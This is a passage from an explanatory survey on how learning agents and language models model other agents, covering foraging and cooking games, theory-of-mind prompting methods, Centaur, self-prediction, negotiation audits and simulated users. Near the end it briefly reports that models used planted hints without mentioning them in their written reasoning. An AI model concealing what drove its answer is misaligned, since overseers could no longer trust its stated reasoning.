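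Now suppose the side route takes 12 seconds. If p is the probability that the colleague is in the main aisle, the main aisle takes 10 + 4p seconds on average, so the robot should take the side route when p is above 0.5. At p = 0.5, a perfect forecast would cut the average from 12 seconds to 11. At p = 0.05, it would cut the average only from 10.2 seconds to 10.1, because the robot would rarely change its route.

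A better prediction can lead to a worse choice if another part of the decision process is flawed, as with the short-sighted planner in the driving study. To find out whether an agent model is useful, experimenters therefore have to compare the rewards agents earn with and without it.

### Foraging in fog

Petran and Edelkamp (2027) made this comparison in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, a conference paper released in October 2026. They used a game where two players compete for food on an 11 × 11 grid. A player earns 1 point for each piece of food it reaches first, or half a point if both arrive together. Players can see 2 squares in thick fog and 5 in thin fog, but never through walls. One map has five pieces of food crowded into the middle, and the other has seven scattered behind walls. The maps are symmetrical, so two equally good players should each score half the points, which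 is 2.5 on the first map and 3.5 on the second. This score is the *game value*.

The basic learner is a network that estimates the future reward from each move. A second learner has the same network plus an opponent model, a transformer that takes up to 50 of the learner's past observations as input. The transformer outputs a heatmap of the probability that the opponent is heading for each of the 121 squares. This heatmap is added as an extra layer to the network's grid input, so the network can compare the opponent's likely destination with the positions of walls and food.

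The opponent doesn't reveal its destination, so the program labels the training data after each game by working backwards through the record. If the opponent ate on move 5 and next ate on move 12, the label for moves 6 to 12 is the square where it ate on move 12. If it found no more food, the label for the remaining moves is its final position. The program also blurs each label, so a guess that is one square out is penalized less than a guess on the wrong side of the map.

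Petran and Edelkamp first trained the transformer on games between scripted players. When they skipped this step, the early heatmaps were noise, and the main network learned to ignore them and didn't recover.

Both learners trained against a scripted forager that heads for the nearest food and gives up on it if the learner seems closer. On the scattered map, the learner with the opponent model earned 95% of the game value in thick fog and 99.9% in thin fog. The basic learner earned 77% and 88%.

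Petran and Edelkamp then tested both learners against a forager that neither had played before, which picks a piece of food at random and sticks with it. The learner with the model led by 0.31 points in thick fog and 0.52 in thin fog, though the first figure is no larger than its standard deviation across training runs. The transformer's practice games had included this forager, so the test shows that the learner's policy carried over to a new opponent, but not that the heatmaps would carry over too.

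The advantage vanished in two cases. One was against a "tracker", which sees through the fog, races to the food nearest the learner and waits there to block it. The lead fell to 0.12 points in thick fog and 0.02 in thin fog, well within the variation between runs. Fog hides a forager's destination from the learner, but a tracker's depends on the learner's own position, which the learner knows.

The other case was the crowded map, where a player that loses one piece of food can quickly reach another, so it gains little by knowing which piece the opponent wants. Whenever the basic learner trained successfully, both learners earned close to the full game value or slightly more.

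### Blanking the heatmap

An opponent model can help a learner choose moves during play, or it can make the learner's training steadier. To separate the two effects, Petran and Edelkamp replaced the heatmap with zeros after training and let the learners keep playing. The learners should then lose any lead that came from reading the opponent's destination but keep any that came from steadier training.

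The learners discussed so far update their estimates from the rewards of the next three moves. Petran and Edelkamp also trained learners that use only the next move's reward, which makes training less stable when food is rare. In thin fog on the scattered map, all three runs of the basic one-step learner collapsed, ending at 37–46% of the game value. No run with the opponent model collapsed on either map.

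The table shows the lead over the basic learner, in points, against the forager used in training.

| Map, fog and type of update | Lead with heatmap | Lead with heatmap blanked |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered, thick fog, three-step | 0.64 | −0.47 |
| Scattered, thin fog, three-step | 0.41 | −0.07 |
| Scattered, thin fog, one-step | 1.50 | 0.84 |
| Crowded, thick fog, one-step | 0.57 | 0.53 |

With three-step updates, the lead disappeared, so the learner had been using the heatmap to choose its moves. The loss was larger in thick fog, where the learner could see less for itself. With one-step updates, more than half of the lead remained on the scattered map and nearly all of it on the crowded one, so in that case the model had mainly helped the network learn.

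The test doesn't separate the effects perfectly. The network had never trained with a blank heatmap, so the unfamiliar input may account for some of the drop. The heatmap also summarises past observations that the basic learner doesn't receive, so a basic learner with memory might have closed part of the gap. Each setting had only three training runs.

Giving both learners a simpler aid as well, a map of where the food and the opponent probably were, closed much of the gap. In thin fog, the lead on the scattered map fell from 0.96 points to 0.04, averaged over both types of update, partly because the basic learner improved and partly because the other got worse. In thick fog, the lead fell only from 0.90 to 0.60, so inferring the opponent's destination still helped when the learner rarely saw the opponent.

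### Cooking with strangers

Wrong expectations about another agent usually do more damage in cooperation than in competition. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, an agent expects a perfect opponent and picks the option that guarantees it 3 points. When the opponent makes a mistake, the agent gets 7 instead. In the cooperative game, the agent expects a perfect partner and tries for 8 points, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1.

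Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in a simplified version of Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it, and both receive the same reward. For each of five kitchens, they fitted a behaviour-cloning model to recorded games between people, then trained an agent with that model as its partner. Sixty people each played with this agent, with one trained in self-play, or with one trained in a population of other artificial agents.

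The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best rival in the other two. The rivals behaved rigidly. In one kitchen, they relied on everyone walking round in the same direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

The human model served only as a training partner here, and the agent made no explicit predictions during play. Carroll and colleagues also gave a planner a human model to use while playing with a simulated person. The planner did well when it had the exact model of its partner, but when its model came from a different half of the recorded games than the simulated person did, it got stuck in loops and could do much worse.

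Carroll and colleagues give another possible reason the agent did well with people. A cloned human is more erratic than a self-play partner, so it may simply have led the agent into a wider range of situations. Later work supports this explanation. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents separately in self-play and kept a copy of each from the start, middle and end of its training. They then trained a new agent to work with all 96 copies. The separately trained agents have different habits, and the early copies stand in for unskilled partners.

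In a study with 114 people, this agent scored higher than one trained with a human model, and people preferred it. Without the early copies, deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 per game to 4.7. But Strouse and colleagues had only five recorded games per kitchen for their human models, fewer than in the 2019 study, so a better model might have narrowed the gap between the two agents.

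Training with varied partners can also be enough to make an agent a better partner than a person. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in one of the kitchens. Only the agent trained on deliberately different conventions scored higher with them than an expert human partner did.

Training an agent with varied partners doesn't prepare it for a preference that none of them has. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and wants to cook tomato soup. An agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method adds onions anyway, making the mixture worthless. Its training partners had different habits, but they all tried to make the highest-scoring soups.

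The original Overcooked may also be a poor test of partner modelling. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) found that agents fail with new partners largely because those partners lead them into situations they never met in training. Adding such situations to the training reduced the problem without any model of the partner. The paper therefore introduces a harder version, in which some kitchens require the partners to form a convention while they play.

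### Choosing a strategy to fit the partner

A signalling game in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* shows why using one routine with every partner can lose points. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob gains 1 point for guessing the number correctly, loses 1 for a wrong guess, and gets 0 for passing. He then sees the number. There are 24 codes that give each number its own letter. If Bob knows nothing about Alice's code, he has a one in four chance of guessing correctly and loses half a point per guess on average, so he should pass. Once he has worked out the code, he can gain a point in every round.

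When the researchers trained a single Bob with more and more Alices, he tended to settle on a fixed routine instead of learning to work out each code. Their alternative, published in February 2026, trains several specialists and chooses among them. In Overcooked it works like this:

1. The program trains ten pairs of partners with different random bonuses, so that they develop different habits.
2. It swaps members between pairs and measures how similar any two pairs A and B are:

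   similarity = (score of A₁ with B₂ + score of B₁ with A₂) / (score of pair A + score of pair B)

If each pair scores 200 and each mixed team scores 100, the similarity is 0.5. The method groups similar pairs and trains one specialist to work with each group. For each group, it also trains a network to predict a partner's next intention, such as putting an onion in a pot, and it trains a general network on all the groups. During play, it uses the specialist for the group whose network's predictions have been closest to the general network's.

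This method matched or beat a single agent trained with all ten pairs in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the kitchen. In the hardest kitchen, its lead grew as the number of training partners rose from 5 to 75. Choosing specialists without the prediction networks gave lower scores.

The content of the predictions mattered less. The main version distinguished 44 intentions, but a version that predicted only the six basic moves did nearly as well on average. Another method for choosing specialists matched the moves of the partner's original teammate more often but earned less reward overall. All the partners were trained agents, so it isn't clear how well the method would work with people.

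Programs written by language models now do far better than earlier methods in the harder version of Overcooked. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model up to two hours to write a policy as code and test it with a copy of itself. They then paired programs from separate runs. In the two kitchens that require a new convention during play, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 172 and 218 points, compared with 6 and 23 for the best earlier method they tested.

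Some of these programs contain an explicit partner model. They predict the partner's responses, or detect when the partner has departed from a convention and switch to a different one. Chirra and colleagues didn't remove this code to see how much it contributes, or test the programs with people.

Their experiment with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints, comes closer to measuring how much knowledge of a partner helps. When paired with a bot that follows a convention popular among human players, Fable's programs averaged 14.87 points out of 25 without instructions and 20.25 with a written description of the convention. The description helped only with the bot that used the convention. With bots trained on records of human games, it lowered the average slightly, from 19.34 to 18.17.

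### Modelling a co-player by its effect on reward

An agent model has to leave out most details, and what it should keep depends on the game. The opponent's next move is all that matters in rock-paper-scissors, while in chess it is more useful to predict later positions. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) therefore gives a learner four summaries of its co-players. Three predict the co-players' next actions, what the co-players can see, and the future state of the game. The fourth predicts the learner's own reward over the next few steps, so two opponents that act differently but reduce the learner's reward by the same amount can look alike in this summary.

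To train the reward summary, the program compares it with the reward totals that followed many different moments of play. It scores how well the summary matches each total, and makes this loss as small as possible:

Loss = −log [ exp(m / τ) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ / τ) ]

Here m is the match between the summary and the total that actually followed, the sum covers all the totals in the batch, and a useful value for τ is 0.2. With four totals, the loss is log 4, or 1.39, if the summary matches them all equally well. It falls to 0.34 if the summary scores 0.6 for the right total and 0.2 for each of the others. The summary can therefore drop any detail of the opponent's behaviour that doesn't help to identify the reward.

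Another network learns how much weight to give each of the four summaries and passes the mixture to the policy. The researchers tested the mixture, and each summary alone, in four games:

| Game | What happened |
|---|---|
| Predator and prey | The reward summary was the best single one, and the mixture matched it |
| Foraging, with some food that takes two players to collect | The reward summary was the best single one, and the mixture beat it |
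| Football against six opponents | The action summary, generally weak elsewhere, did well, and the mixture beat every single summary |
| Simplified poker | The summary of what the opponent sees was best, slightly ahead of the mixture, and the reward summary did poorly |

In the first game, the learner is the prey. It gains a point for touching exactly one predator but loses a point for touching several. Its reward depends directly on how the predators move together, which may be why the reward summary worked so well. In poker, the learner mainly needs to infer a hidden card.

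The mixture generally beat a learner with no opponent model, but an older method that predicts future states did worse than that learner in one version of the predator game. In that version, the prey could see only nearby predators, and the predators' strategies were fairly similar. Differences between the methods generally grew as the opponents became more varied.

When the prey could see every predator, the mixture still outperformed the learner with no model, but a simpler design that learned all four predictions in one network no longer did. Seeing where the predators are doesn't reveal what strategy they are following, so a model can still help in a fully visible game. The mixture takes more computing time, at 5.2 milliseconds per decision compared with 1.8 for the learner with no model.

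### When modelling has paid

Modelling another agent has helped most clearly when the best action depended on something about that agent that the learner could neither see nor easily work out from its own position. The learner also had to discover this early enough to change what it did. These conditions held for a forager's destination in thick fog and for Alice's code, but not for the tracker's target or the food on the crowded map.

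Where a model of its partner would help, a network may form one without special training. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* by Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), an agent with a memory learned to play Overcooked from reward alone, with partners that were fast at some tasks and slow at others. The agent could decide which task its partner worked on. After training, a simple classifier could predict the partner's speed at each task from the agent's memory. When the partner changed halfway through a game, agents trained for such changes reassigned the tasks to suit the new partner.

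Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained agents that had no control over the partner's task. These agents' memories held much less information about their partners' speeds, even less than the memory of an agent trained with only one partner. The agents learned about their partners mainly when they could use the information.

An explicit model is therefore easiest to justify when an agent learns too slowly or unreliably from reward alone, as did the one-step foragers and the agent without a model in the Self Other-Modeling coin game. Designers can check whether a model of the other agent's goal is worth building by first giving the learner the true goal, as the Self Other-Modeling experiments did to set an upper bound. If the learner earns no more reward with the true goal, a model that estimates that goal is unlikely to help.

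## How language models predict other agents

A language model starts out as a learned predictor. The first stage of training uses a vast amount of text and adjusts the model's weights to give a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that came next. The loss is the same −log error as in behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the situation and the next word as the action. Because the text comes from millions of writers, the model also has to infer from a few sentences what kind of person is writing, much as the ToMnet infers what an agent is like from a few episodes.

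Further training then turns the predictor into an assistant with its own tendencies. If a user asks the assistant what a nervous house buyer would say to an estate agent, the network that writes the assistant's replies also writes the buyer's. A robot can keep its policy and its predictor in separate networks, but a language model uses one network for both, so it is hard to tell from outside whether it is simulating the other agent or predicting from learned patterns. If it is simulating, its answers should change with the other agent's information and goals, and drift towards the model's own when those are unclear. Answers recalled from patterns should depend more on how the question is worded and how similar questions are usually answered.

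### Filtering the story

Some prompts are designed to make a model simulate another agent. Suppose Liam sees a radish in a crate and leaves, and Owen then moves the radish to a bottle. Asked where Liam will look, a model may answer "bottle", because that is where the radish is. SimToM, a method from *Think Twice* (2023), uses two prompts. In response to the first, the model cuts the story down to the events Liam knows about. In response to the second, it answers the question using the shortened story. The idea, which comes from simulation theory, is to put the model in Liam's position by limiting it to what he knows.

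The filtering itself often goes wrong. *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) checked how GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, filtered the stories for 50 false-belief questions. The model kept events the character didn't know about in 18% of cases and removed events the character did know about in 30%. In the radish story, it also deleted the sentence that put the radish in the crate, and then answered "bottle".

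Jeon and Lee's own prompt gives the model the full story and instructs it to identify which events the character does and doesn't know about, then think step by step. This is like tagging each fact as known or unknown, except that the model can still refer back to what the character saw earlier. With this prompt, the two kinds of error fell to 2% and 6%.

With GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024, filtering hardly helped. Compared with a prompt that only said to think step by step, SimToM scored 2.0 points lower on one test and 0.5 and 1.4 points higher on two others. Jeon and Lee's prompt scored 3.4, 12.9 and 7.4 points higher on the same tests. With Gemma 3, a small model from 2025, SimToM scored 67.8% on one set of false-belief questions, while simply asking for the answer scored 75.8%.

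Part of the benefit may come just from mentioning the character. In one check with GPT-3.5-Turbo, Jeon and Lee replaced their question with an instruction to completely ignore what the character thinks. The model answered 76.7% of false-belief questions correctly, compared with 83.5% with their original question, 57.8% with a remark about the weather and 55.3% with the ordinary step-by-step prompt.

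### Knowing a belief without using it

Language models can identify what a character believes and still mispredict what the character will do. For example, suppose a shopper picks up a carton of milk that has gone sour, with no sign of it on the outside. One question is whether the shopper knows the milk is sour, and another is whether the shopper will pay for it or put it back. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three small open models on pairs like this in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. Llama 3.1 8B answered 99.4% of the mental-state questions correctly but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions.

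Each question had two options, so guessing would have scored 50%. The model scored 28.9%, so it usually chose the wrong answer, probably the one that would suit someone who knew everything in the story. Adding a reminder of the character's mental state raised the score to 63.2%. Combining this with brief training of a small set of added weights on a related question raised it to 69.7%.

The model therefore had much of the knowledge it needed but didn't apply it without help. Showing it an answered question about the same kind of scenario raised its accuracy in predicting behaviour to 66.0%, but its accuracy in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

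More reasoning doesn't reliably improve language models' performance on tests of theory of mind. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning models, which reason at length before answering, with non-reasoning models from the same series. The reasoning models did better on one test, worse in every comparison on another and worse in most comparisons on a third.

### Proposing mental states and weighing them

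*AutoToM* imposes more structure than a prompt does. It carries out inverse planning, but a language model supplies everything that a researcher would normally write by hand:

1. The language model turns the story into a timeline of situations, actions and remarks.
2. It proposes the simplest agent model that could answer the question, perhaps with only a belief at the last moment of the story.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable, and the system discards the implausible ones.
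4. It estimates the separate probabilities, such as how likely an action is given a certain belief. Ordinary arithmetic then combines them by Bayes' rule.
5. If the answer is still uncertain, the system adds another variable, such as a goal, or an earlier moment, and repeats the calculation.

To decide whether an addition is worthwhile, the system scores each agent model by

utility = −(entropy of the answer) − α × (number of hidden variables)

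In one story, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while Noor is busy. The first agent model assigns a 50% chance to Noor believing the pitcher holds oat milk and 50% to her believing it holds almond milk, an entropy of 1 bit. The expanded model assigns 90% to oat milk, which lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits. The expansion is worth making if the penalty for the extra variables is smaller than this 0.53-bit reduction. The score improves as the agent model becomes more confident, whether or not it is accurate, so a confidently wrong model also ends the search.

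With GPT-4o, AutoToM averaged 82.4% on five tests. GPT-4o alone scored 63.4%, and o3-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 73.9%. In a task where people judged what an agent believed about places it couldn't see, AutoToM's probabilities had a correlation of 0.73 with their ratings, compared with 0.03 for o3-mini. In a simulated household, a helper that used AutoToM to infer another agent's goal sped up the work by 27.7%. A helper that used GPT-4o directly sped it up by 6.8%, about the same as one that picked a goal at random.

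These results depend on a capable language model, because the model estimates every probability. That may be why AutoToM did so poorly with the small models in the ROTE experiments.

### Whether the added structure still helps

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, tested a related system, PIP-ToM, with the much newer GPT-5.4. PIP-ToM keeps a separate store for each character of what that character saw, heard and did. It then adjusts the probabilities in a Bayesian calculation according to whether the stored evidence supports the mental state in question:

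new score = min(1, old score × factor)

The factor is above 1 for evidence in favour, below 1 for evidence against, and exactly 1 if the evidence is missing or irrelevant. Suppose Jessica tells Kevin to look for a magazine in a cabinet, and he finds nothing. Her remark is evidence that she was trying to help if she believed the magazine was there, but evidence that she was misleading him if she believed it was on the table. With made-up factors of 1.4 and 0.5, a score of 0.6 for "Jessica wants to help" would become 0.84 in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

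The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests. MMToM-QA is about a person looking for things at home, MuMA-ToM is about people who help or hinder each other, and Hi-ToM is about beliefs nested up to four levels deep.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with AutoToM | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with PIP-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA, beliefs | 55.7 | 96.7 | 98.0 | 99.7 |
| MMToM-QA, goals | 32.3 | 69.3 | 49.7 | 91.3 |
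| MuMA-ToM | 63.6 | 81.4 | 85.5 | 94.6 |
| Hi-ToM | 50.0 | 72.5 | 87.0 | 95.5 |

GPT-5.4 needs almost no help with simple beliefs, and on three of the four rows it does better alone than GPT-4o does with AutoToM. The exception is goals, where GPT-5.4 alone does no better than guessing between the two options. A story can state what someone saw, but the model has to infer a goal from the person's actions, which is what inverse planning was designed for.

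The comparison probably overstates the benefit a little. Liao and colleagues gave PIP-ToM and AutoToM the same written record of events in the videos, but they don't say whether GPT-5.4 alone received it too. On Hi-ToM, which consists only of text, the gain was 8.5 points. GPT-5.4 is also no longer among the strongest models, so the gap may have narrowed since.

In a more controlled test of separate stores, Liao and colleagues took 50 stories and varied where an object moved and whether a character saw it move. When the character didn't see the move, the system gave the character's belief correctly only 22% of the time without separate stores and 99% of the time with them. Both versions always gave the object's real location correctly, so the stores helped by stopping the system from attributing its own knowledge to the character.

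### Centaur

Researchers can turn a language model into a more specialised learned predictor by training it further on records of human behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced the best-known example in *Centaur* (2024). They described 160 psychology experiments in ordinary language and trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict what each participant chose. The data cover more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices, according to the version published in *Nature*, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Centaur can make a prediction for any experiment that someone can describe in words.

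One of the experiments, the two-step task, tests whether people plan. In a common version, a participant picks one of two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes flies to the other ship's planet, and the participant may find treasure on whichever planet the ship reaches. Suppose the first ship flies to the second ship's planet and the participant finds treasure. A model-free learner picks the first ship again because that choice led to treasure. A planner picks the second ship because it usually flies to that planet. Most people do something in between.

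*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur's average negative log-likelihood on human choices in this task is 0.51, equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of 60%. Tossing a coin would give 50%, or a score of 0.69. When Centaur plays the game, it also reproduces the range of human strategies, from model-free to planning. However, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for working out where each ship will probably lead. Nobody has shown that Centaur uses planning to produce the choices that resemble it.

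Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur understands its tasks. In one test, they replaced the instructions with "Please choose option A". Centaur kept choosing the correct answers to the original task, whereas a person would choose A.

Training could produce this behaviour because the participants in the records were nearly always trying to do the task in front of them. A network could therefore predict them well from the form of the task while making little use of the instructions. This is a problem for using Centaur as a theory of the mind, and also for using it only to make predictions, because a new experiment may differ from an old one only in its instructions.

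Centaur also differs from people in ways that choices alone don't show. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from those of humans. Centaur is still accurate at predicting choices like those in its records.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

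If a language model can simulate anyone, it should be able to simulate itself. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues tested this by training one model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether its answer to a certain sum would be even. They then trained a second model on the same records of the first model's behaviour.

Both models had the same evidence, but only the first could draw on the process that produced the answers. It predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model predicted it, and its confidence was a better indicator of whether it was right. *Looking Inward* concludes that the first model has privileged access to information about itself, a form of introspection.

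*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a simpler explanation from later work by other researchers, who found that models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them. If two models give the same answer to 80% of questions, each can predict the other correctly 80% of the time just by giving its own answer. A model resembles itself most, so it should predict itself best, and the researchers found no advantage in self-prediction beyond that.

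*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others because they can use their own learned concepts, but it doesn't accept that they are aware of how they process information. The weaker conclusion is the useful one for agent modelling because it describes own-policy simulation, which requires the predictor and the other agent to be alike.

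Language models don't always predict even their own behavior well. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's stated judgments matched the probabilities it gave the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. In another experiment, where a model could follow either of two decision rules, every model tested was only slightly better than chance at predicting which one it would use.

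*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter comparison. A model writes a sentence and then estimates its own *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. A high temperature tends to produce strange sentences, so the model may estimate it correctly just by reading the sentence, as any other reader could. The estimate counts as introspection only if it is more accurate than one from a different model given the same prompt and sentence.

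### Projection in negotiations

A model that uses itself to predict others should make egocentric errors. Li, Chen and colleagues found such errors in an audit of simulated negotiations by changing the model's own goals (*Mind or Message?*, September 2026).

In one experiment, language models negotiated 160 deals, such as the terms of a job. Each deal covered five issues with five possible settings each, giving 3,125 possible agreements. Each side had a private table of how many points each setting was worth to it, and the two sides always had different top priorities. On one issue, both sides wanted the same setting.

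The models reached agreement 96.2% of the time, and the conversations read like competent bargaining. But only 0.7% of the agreements were efficient, meaning that no other deal would have been better for one side without being worse for the other. In 76.6% of all agreements, the two sides failed to choose the setting they both wanted. An agreement picked at random from those acceptable to both sides would have done about as well on both measures. The models did somewhat better than random choice on total points, losing 20.5% of the available value instead of 24.1%.

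Li and colleagues then kept the transcripts fixed and asked a model what each negotiator wanted. In the main test, the model read the transcript as an outsider with its own points table, which matched the negotiator's in one version and reversed it in the other. The transcript was the same in both versions, so the model's answers should have been the same too. The model correctly named the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time with the matching table and 51.6% with the reversed one.

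A rough calculation shows how much projection this implies. Suppose that the model simply gives its own top priority in a share s of cases, and otherwise reads the transcript and is right with probability a. Projection is always right with the matching table and always wrong with the reversed one, so

s + (1 − s)a = 0.666 and (1 − s)a = 0.516

This gives s = 0.15 and a = 0.61. When the model instead answered as one of the two negotiators, projection would always have been wrong, because the negotiators' top priorities differed. The calculation predicts 51.6% accuracy in that case, and the actual accuracy was 51.2%. The fit suggests that the effect is steady, but it doesn't prove that the model either projects or reads in each case.

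Other changes had less effect. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a firmer or softer tone changed accuracy by 5.3 points, and calling the negotiator senior or junior didn't change it. The model's confidence was nearly the same when it was right (0.54) as when it was wrong (0.52), so it was of little use for identifying errors.

Li and colleagues also asked what each negotiator thought the other believed about it. These answers matched the other's stated belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was right only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the models follow the conversation well but are poor at working out what the negotiators have in mind. However, a single model answered every question in the audit for both negotiators, so it was predicting its own answer to a similar question, which the work on self-prediction suggests it should be good at. For the same reason,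 the 15-point effect needs repeating with other models.

### Simulated users

Developers already rely on language models to predict people, because testing an assistant on real users is slow and expensive. In τ-bench, a widely used test, a language model plays a customer with a request, such as returning an order, and the assistant has to handle it.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike, and they rarely showed realistic frustration or vagueness. Assistants therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave higher ratings than people did, so a developer who used them as both customers and judges would overestimate an assistant on both measures.

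The error introduced by simulated users varies, so developers can't correct it by subtracting a fixed amount. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made assistants look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Averaging the results can hide these errors. For example, if the true success rates were 70% on moderately difficult tasks and 40% on hard ones, and the simulated rates were 80% and 30%, both averages would be 55%.

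Switching simulators changed an assistant's success rate by up to 9 points, which could easily reverse the ranking of two competing assistants. The simulators were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

The excess cooperation may be another case of projection. Most simulators are assistants that developers have trained to be clear, patient and helpful, and those habits probably carry over into the customers they play. If so, telling a simulator to play a difficult customer would only partly solve the problem.

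Training an assistant on simulated users is riskier than testing it on them. An assistant that learns from reward adapts to its partner's habits, as the self-play agents in Overcooked did. If simulated customers always give their order number when asked, the assistant gets no training in what to do when a real customer can't find it.

### What answers and internal activity can establish

One correct answer is weak evidence of how a model reached it, because the model may have seen a similar story in training. Changing one thing at a time gives better evidence. Replacing Centaur's instructions, moving an object out of a character's sight and swapping the reader's points table each showed what a prediction depended on, or failed to depend on. Such tests can rule out explanations, as the audit ruled out the claim that the model inferred the negotiators' priorities from the transcript alone.

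The model in the audit may have simulated the negotiator by considering what it would want in the negotiator's place. It may also have copied the most prominent numbers in its prompt, which happened to be the model's own. Both processes would move the answers in the same direction, so we can't tell from the results which one occurred.

Asking the model how it decided doesn't settle the question either. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in prompts. The models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning. Similarly, people in experiments from the 1970s confidently gave reasons for their choices that were not the real causes.

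Researchers can instead examine the network's internal activity. If a simple classifier can decode a character's belief from that activity, the network contains the information but may not use it. The chess network that predicted beginners' blunders still represented the threats that the predicted moves did not address. Llama scored 99.4% on mental states and 28.9% on behaviour, which suggests a similar gap between having information and using it, though Saxena and colleagues measured only its answers.

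To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see what happens. In *concept injection*, they add the pattern of activity for a concept to a running model and check whether the model reports the concept. So far they have used this method mainly to study introspection, for which the overall evidence is mixed, according to the survey.

The same kind of intervention could test for simulation. Researchers could alter the activity that leads a model to choose one option for itself, while keeping the text about another agent the same. If the model's predictions of the other agent's choice shifted in the same direction as its own choices, its predictions and choices would share a process, as simulation requires. If only its own choices changed, its predictions would rely on something it had learned about others.
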